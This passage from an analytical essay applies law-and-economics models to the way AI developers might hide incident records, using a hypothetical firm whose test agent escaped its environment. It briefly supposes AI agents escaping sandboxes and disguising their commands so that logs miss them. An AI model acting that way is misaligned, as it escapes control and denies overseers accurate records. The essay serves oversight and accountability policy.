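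The formula treats a company as one person, but its managers and shareholders can have different interests. A manager who expects to lose her job over an incident may hide it even if hiding incidents loses shareholders money on average. She may also hide it because the company would pay the fine and she would keep her bonus.

### Four sanctions compared

The table applies the formula to Corvane. For the suspension, we assume that the product earns Corvane $1 million a day in profit and stays off the market for 90 days.

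| Sanction | Penalty on discovery (F) | Total loss on discovery (S) | Withholding pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine with a flat $1 million cap | $1 million | $25 million | 96% |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $60 million | $84 million | 29% |
| Presumption that loses the lawsuit, if someone must first expose a lie | $4 million | $28 million | 86% |
| 90-day suspension of the product | $90 million | $114 million | 21% |

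The flat cap barely affects the decision. Corvane would have to be almost certain of discovery before $1 million made a difference.

The presumption can work even if nobody ever finds the transcripts. If the court presumes the facts against Corvane whenever it fails to produce them, withholding costs $40 million and disclosure costs $36 million on average, so Corvane does better by disclosing. The presumption looks weak in the table because its only penalty is this $4 million gap between losing for certain and losing nine times out of ten. Corvane can avoid the presumption only by claiming that the transcripts never existed, and only if the presumption does not cover records that a company failed to keep.

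A suspension also works if Corvane openly refuses to disclose, because the regulator does not need to detect anything. It can suspend the product until Corvane complies, and 24 days of suspension would cancel the gain from withholding.

Raising the chance of discovery can do more to deter hiding records than raising the penalty. The fine would have to be 3.6 times the European maximum if the chance of discovery were 10%, but at 30% a fine of $56 million would be enough, which is within the maximum.

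### Why silence can give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that silence can reveal bad news even when there is no penalty for staying silent. They wrote about sellers who know more than buyers about their products, but the argument applies equally to defendants and judges.

Suppose five developers each have an incident log. If a judge could read the logs, she would award damages of $10 million, $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million. She knows that all five logs exist but not what they contain, so she orders each developer that withholds its log to pay the average damages for all those that withhold theirs.

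If nobody disclosed, each developer would pay the average, $30 million. The developers with the $10 million and $20 million logs would therefore disclose them. The average for the remaining three would then be $40 million, so the developer with the $30 million log would disclose too. That would raise the average to $45 million, and the developer with the $40 million log would disclose. The judge could then infer that the one developer still silent has the $50 million log.

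The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap, the judge can check that a log is genuine, and she draws the right conclusion from silence. Above all, she has to know that the company has a log. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies with bad news can stay silent if outsiders are not sure the companies have any information to disclose.

If the example also includes five developers that caused the same range of harm but have no log, the judge cannot tell them from companies that are hiding one. The developers with the $10 million, $20 million and $30 million logs still disclose, but those with the $40 million and $50 million logs now stay silent. The seven silent developers each pay the group's average, about $34 million, so the developer with the worst log saves about $16 million. The developers without logs pay about $4 million too much on average.

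Most disputes over AI records resemble Dye's case. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports the publishers' claim that OpenAI concealed its search tools for two years. If that is true, the publishers could not draw any conclusion from OpenAI's failure to mention the tools. A law requiring developers to keep particular logs would move more disputes into Grossman and Milgrom's case, because the judge would know that those logs should exist.

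### How heavily to punish silence

A judge can penalize silence but must decide how severely. Shavell (1989), in *Optimal Sanctions and the Incentive to Provide Evidence to Legal Tribunals*, concluded that if the court knows a party has the evidence, the penalty for silence should exceed the worst penalty the party could face for what the evidence shows. The party will then disclose, and the court will rarely have to impose the penalty.

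If the court doesn't know whether a party has the evidence, a severe penalty will sometimes fall on someone who has nothing to disclose, and fear of this might stop people from doing useful things. A low penalty avoids that problem, but people with the most damaging evidence will choose to pay it rather than disclose. In Shavell's example, in which companies cause varying amounts of harm and can only sometimes prove how much, the best penalty for silence is between zero and the largest possible harm.

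Shavell's solution also reduces the amount that companies pay when they do disclose. Suppose companies have an 80% chance of being able to prove how much harm they caused, and the penalty for silence is $50 million. A company that caused $40 million of harm should pay only $37.5 million if it proves the amount. The discount makes up for the 20% chance that it would have had no proof and paid $50 million, so its expected payment is still $40 million. A company that caused $80 million of harm says nothing and pays $50 million.

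This supports severe sanctions for failing to disclose Corvane's transcripts, because Pellworth can show they existed on 25 March, but not for failing to disclose a staff message that Pellworth only suspects someone wrote.

However, Shavell treats the chance of having the evidence as fixed, whereas an AI developer can change it by deleting logs sooner or not storing them. If courts are lenient whenever a log is missing, developers will keep fewer logs. Courts should give a developer the benefit of the doubt only for records it could not reasonably have kept.

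### How harsher penalties encourage better concealment

A higher penalty also gives a company more reason to hide a violation. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls this the "detection avoidance principle". A longer sentence for fraud deters some people, but those who still commit fraud will put more effort into covering it up.

Suppose the chance of discovery is 10% and Parliament or Congress sets the penalty at $216 million, exactly enough to make withholding unprofitable for Corvane. Corvane can spend $5 million on lawyers and software to halve that chance. If the penalty were $60 million, this would save it only $4.2 million on average, so it would not spend the money. With the $216 million penalty, it would save $12 million on average. Its expected cost of withholding would fall from $24 million to $17 million, including the $5 million, and withholding would be profitable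 again.

Sanchirico points out that punishing the cover-up as well gives a company a reason to cover that up too. To discourage every layer of concealment, the law would have to punish each one more than the last, and no court could reliably tell them apart. He adds that American sentencing guidelines tend to punish later layers less than earlier ones.

Sanctions that only raise the offender's chance of losing the lawsuit are especially weak. Suppose Corvane destroys the transcripts, and an adverse inference raises Pellworth's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. Corvane then expects to pay $24 million. It would have expected to pay $36 million if it had kept the transcripts and handed them over, so destroying them saves it $12 million even though the court caught it.

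Sanchirico would keep these sanctions but put more effort into making concealment less productive, so that each dollar spent on it buys less protection. For example, if employees have reason to keep copies of documents in case they later want a deal with prosecutors, a company gains less by destroying the originals. Simply making concealment more difficult may not help, because companies may respond by trying harder.

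The law can deter wrongdoing even when some records are missing. *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) argues that trials should serve mainly to influence everyday behaviour, not just to establish what happened. If Corvane had expected to pay at least $12 million even after hiding the transcripts, it might still have built a more secure test environment, which would have cost $5 million. This is a fair point about damages, but it matters less for safety, because other developers need to know how the agent escaped and cannot learn that from the size of Corvane's payment.

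### How often courts sanction missing evidence

Most of the available figures describe American courts before a 2015 rule change required proof of intent for the harshest sanctions over lost electronic records. *Motions for Sanctions Based Upon Spoliation of Evidence in Civil Cases* (Lee, 2011) was written for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. Lee searched the court records of 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 districts in 2007 and 2008. A party filed a motion raising spoliation in 209 of them, about 0.15%.

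In 153 of those cases, a party had asked for sanctions. Judges granted 27 of the 95 requests they decided, or 28%. Many of the other cases settled before a ruling. For electronic records, judges granted 20 of 58 requests, or 34%. The most common sanction was an adverse inference instruction, and only one case ended in a default judgment.

*Sanctions for E-Discovery Violations* (Willoughby, 2010) found a much higher success rate in published decisions. Of 401 federal cases in which a party sought sanctions over electronic records, judges imposed them in 230, or 57%. The number of awards reached 46 in 2009, according to the ABA Journal's *E-Discovery Sanctions Reach All-Time High for Litigants and Lawyers*. Judges are probably more likely to publish a decision that imposes a sanction than a routine refusal, so Lee's figure is a better guide to what a party could expect.

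Newer figures are less reliable because they come from a vendor. Logikcull, which sells software for managing discovery, reports that in the three years after the 2015 change, judges fully denied 68% of requests for the harshest sanctions and partly denied another 12%. Still, one would expect fewer requests to succeed after the change made these sanctions harder to obtain.

None of these studies shows how often companies hide evidence without being caught, because no one files a motion about concealment they haven't discovered. Lee also left out cases that courts had transferred to another district for joint handling, a procedure that has brought many of the copyright cases against OpenAI together in New York. He cites a survey in which 7.7% of plaintiffs' lawyers whose cases involved electronic records said that someone had raised spoliation, so the issue comes up more often than parties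 file motions about it.

The success rate still affects the calculation, because a concealment can be discovered without being punished. Suppose Corvane would lose its $24 million gain whenever someone found the transcripts but would pay the $60 million fine in only 28% of those cases. The chance of discovery would then have to exceed 59%, instead of 29%, to make withholding unprofitable on average.

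Sanctions also come late. In Lee's study, spoliation first came up an average of 513 days after the lawsuit began, about twice the length of the average civil case. By then, a start-up might have raised money, released two more models or gone bankrupt.

### What it costs to pursue a record

Finding out what a developer is hiding costs money. The New York Times Company (2026) reported spending $4.2 million on AI lawsuits in the first quarter of 2026. TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time* gives a figure of $2.4 million for the third quarter of 2025, and *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026) gives $3.8 million for the third quarter of 2026. These sums cover all work on the lawsuits, not only the dispute over records, and the Times is also suing Perplexity, another AI company.

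The Times can afford the lawsuits. Its third-quarter operating profit was $121.9 million, about 32 times what it spent on them.

Few other claimants could afford to litigate like the Times, which spends roughly $4 million a quarter, or about $44,000 a day. Claire Aubert, the novelist whose book Corvane's chatbot can recite, could win at most $150,000 in statutory damages for one novel in an American court, which would pay for less than four days of litigation at that rate. She could join a class action or find a lawyer willing to work for a share of the damages, but she would then depend on the lawyer's view of whether the missing records were worth pursuing.

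Lee cites an earlier study in which each type of dispute over electronic records, including spoliation, added about 10% to a party's costs. A developer that starts several such disputes can make a lawsuit too expensive for a small claimant to continue. The chance that hidden records are found therefore depends partly on who was harmed, so a company risks less by hiding them from a novelist than from a newspaper.

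### Ways to raise the chance of discovery

Employees are often the only people who know about a hidden record. If each of ten employees who knew about Corvane's transcripts had an independent 2% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would tell would be 18%. With 100 employees, it would be 87%.

The real chance of detection is probably lower, because colleagues share fears and loyalties. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian, yet the state's permit agency says it learned this from another government agency.

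Legal protection makes employees more likely to speak up. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Corvane's engineer might not qualify, because Pellworth's loss was far from catastrophic, but California's general whistleblower law covers employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of any law. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

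Paying whistleblowers could also make detection more likely. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Under a similar rule, someone who exposed Corvane's transcripts would receive at least $6 million from a $60 million fine. But the rule might also tempt employees to wait until a minor problem could bring a large penalty, or to report it to a regulator before telling anyone who could fix it.

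Outside auditors can find records that no employee mentions, if the developer doesn't choose what they see. Suppose 60 of Corvane's last 10,000 test runs ended in an escape. An auditor who picked 200 transcripts at random would have a 70% chance of finding at least one escape, and picking 500 would raise that to 95%. If Corvane chose the transcripts, or limited the audit to a quiet week, the auditor might find none.

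The auditor must also check that the set of transcripts is complete, for example by comparing their number with the cloud provider's bills. An auditor paid by the developer has a financial reason to withhold bad news. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shredded Enron documents, was Enron's own auditor. An auditor will be more willing to report bad news if a regulator appoints it or the developer cannot dismiss it.

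Another option is to have a storage company keep a copy of the logs that Corvane cannot erase. Corvane would then gain much less by deleting its transcripts. Sanchirico recommends changes like this, which reduce what a company can achieve by destroying evidence. However, hackers might steal the storage company's copy, which would contain sensitive material, including details of security flaws.

A cryptographic fingerprint avoids most of that risk. It is a short string of characters that a mathematical function computes from a file of any length. Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can work out the file from the string or, in practice, write another file that produces the same string.

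Corvane could link these fingerprints in a chain by calculating each one from its transcript and the fingerprint before it. Each evening it would send the number of transcripts and the latest fingerprint to a regulator or another outsider. If it later deleted or edited transcript 17, it could not produce a set of transcripts that matched what it had sent. Web browsers rely on a related system of public logs to detect fraudulent website certificates.

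A fingerprint proves that a record existed, which solves the problem Dye identified. If Corvane had sent one on the evening of 6 March, it could not later have claimed that storage had been off since January.

The fingerprint cannot restore a deleted transcript. It also cannot show that the transcript was accurate, so an agent that disguised its commands before the system took the fingerprint would go undetected. A run that nobody logged would have no fingerprint. The law also requires developers to delete some personal data, so they would need to record the reason for each gap. Still, the method costs little money and reveals almost nothing to competitors.

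### Fewer records and more lawyers

A company can respond to tougher disclosure rules by writing less down. In the Google search case, Judge Mehta found that Google had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence. Executives who saw the messages from OpenAI and Microsoft in the news may now prefer to discuss awkward subjects by phone.

Avoiding written records protects the company in court but makes its systems harder to fix. An engineer investigating the next escape at Corvane would want to know what her colleagues thought on 4 March, but she would have nothing to read if they had only spoken by phone. The problem is worst when the law punishes deletion but does not require companies to create the record. A duty to log what an agent does would limit the damage, because software can create that log automatically, but no law could make staff write down their honest opinions.

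Companies may also put lawyers in charge of incident reviews in the hope of keeping the findings privileged. The lawyers may tell engineers to report orally, avoid guessing at causes and share nothing with other developers. This is sensible advice for a defendant, but a second company may then suffer the same escape because the first did not disclose it.

Courts and regulators could reduce this conflict by treating facts and opinions differently. They could insist on the agent's transcripts, the alerts and a timeline, but accept that a candid discussion of what the company should have done better will stay private or have limited use in a lawsuit. Pellworth would lose some helpful evidence under such a rule, but if nobody would write the analysis without this protection, Pellworth would not have had that evidence anyway.

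### Floods of useless records

Fear of sanctions can also make companies keep or hand over too much. In *Memorandum and Opinion* (2010), Rosenthal, a federal judge in Texas, warned that frequent accusations of spoliation may lead companies to base preservation decisions on fear. Lee agreed that companies might keep too many records for this reason and said that his low figures did not show that the fear was irrational. Even a small risk is worth avoiding if the sanction could decide a large lawsuit.

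AI developers that keep too many records store more of other people's private conversations. They can also conceal information by handing over too much. Suppose Corvane buried the 60 transcripts among 10,000 others. A reader who spent five minutes on each would need about 838 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work. If Corvane faced a fine for leaving something out but no penalty for adding useless material, its lawyers would have a good excuse for sending everything.

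A regulator that received answers like this from more than 30 companies at once would soon have too few staff to review them. It could prevent much of the problem by asking for records from specific dates, requiring an index, and treating a deliberately unusable answer as incomplete.

### Should destruction cost more than refusal?

If the penalty for destroying a record were no higher than the penalty for openly refusing to produce it, a company with very damaging evidence would destroy it, since the destruction might go undetected.

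American law can make destroying records cheaper than refusing to hand them over. If Corvane openly refuses, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proved, and Corvane will probably lose the full $40 million. Suppose instead that Corvane lets a timer erase the transcripts after Pellworth's letter. If there is an even chance that the judge finds this deliberate and enters a default judgment, Corvane has a 50% chance of paying $40 million and otherwise expects to pay $12 million, for an average of $26 million. That is less than the $36 million it would expect to pay after disclosing.

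Deliberate destruction would have to cost Corvane $60 million when the judge recognised it to be no more attractive than disclosure, and $68 million to be no more attractive than refusal. Both figures are more than Corvane would lose from the lawsuit alone, so there would also have to be a fine on top of the damages or prosecution of those responsible.

The extra penalty should apply only if the company acted intentionally or ignored a specific duty to keep the record. Otherwise, a company that lost a log by accident would face a ruinous fine, and its managers might lie about the loss to avoid it.

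### Leniency for prompt disclosure

Suppose Corvane's new chief executive discovers in July that her predecessor hid the transcripts. If coming forward would not reduce the penalty, she has little reason to do so. A lower penalty could persuade her, but the reduction might have to be very large.

If Corvane stays silent and is caught, it loses its $24 million gain and pays a $60 million fine. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence has an expected cost of $25.2 million. If Corvane comes forward, it loses the gain for certain and pays whatever remains of the fine, so the regulator would have to waive more than 98% of the fine to make confessing less expensive than silence. With a 70% chance of discovery, the expected cost of silence rises to $58.8 million, and a discount of just over 42% would be enough. Leniency is therefore more likely to prompt disclosure when companies expect to be caught.

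Under European competition law, the first member of a secret cartel to report it and provide sufficient evidence can escape the entire fine, while later applicants receive smaller discounts. This works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI developer hiding its own incident has no fellow member to fear, although an employee entitled to a reward for reporting it might create the same pressure.

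American aviation offers a model for handling honest mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the aviation regulator finds a violation. The programme excludes accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. In return, the authorities learn about errors they would otherwise never hear about.

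A similar rule for AI incidents could waive the penalty for late reporting if a developer disclosed the incident before anyone else discovered it, preserved the records and handed them over. The rule should not reduce what the developer owes the people it harmed, because Pellworth would then lose compensation in exchange for Corvane's disclosure. The waiver should also cover less of the penalty with each week the company delays after learning of the incident. Otherwise a developer could hide the transcripts until an employee threatened to talk, then claim the same treatment as one that had called the regulator the next morning.
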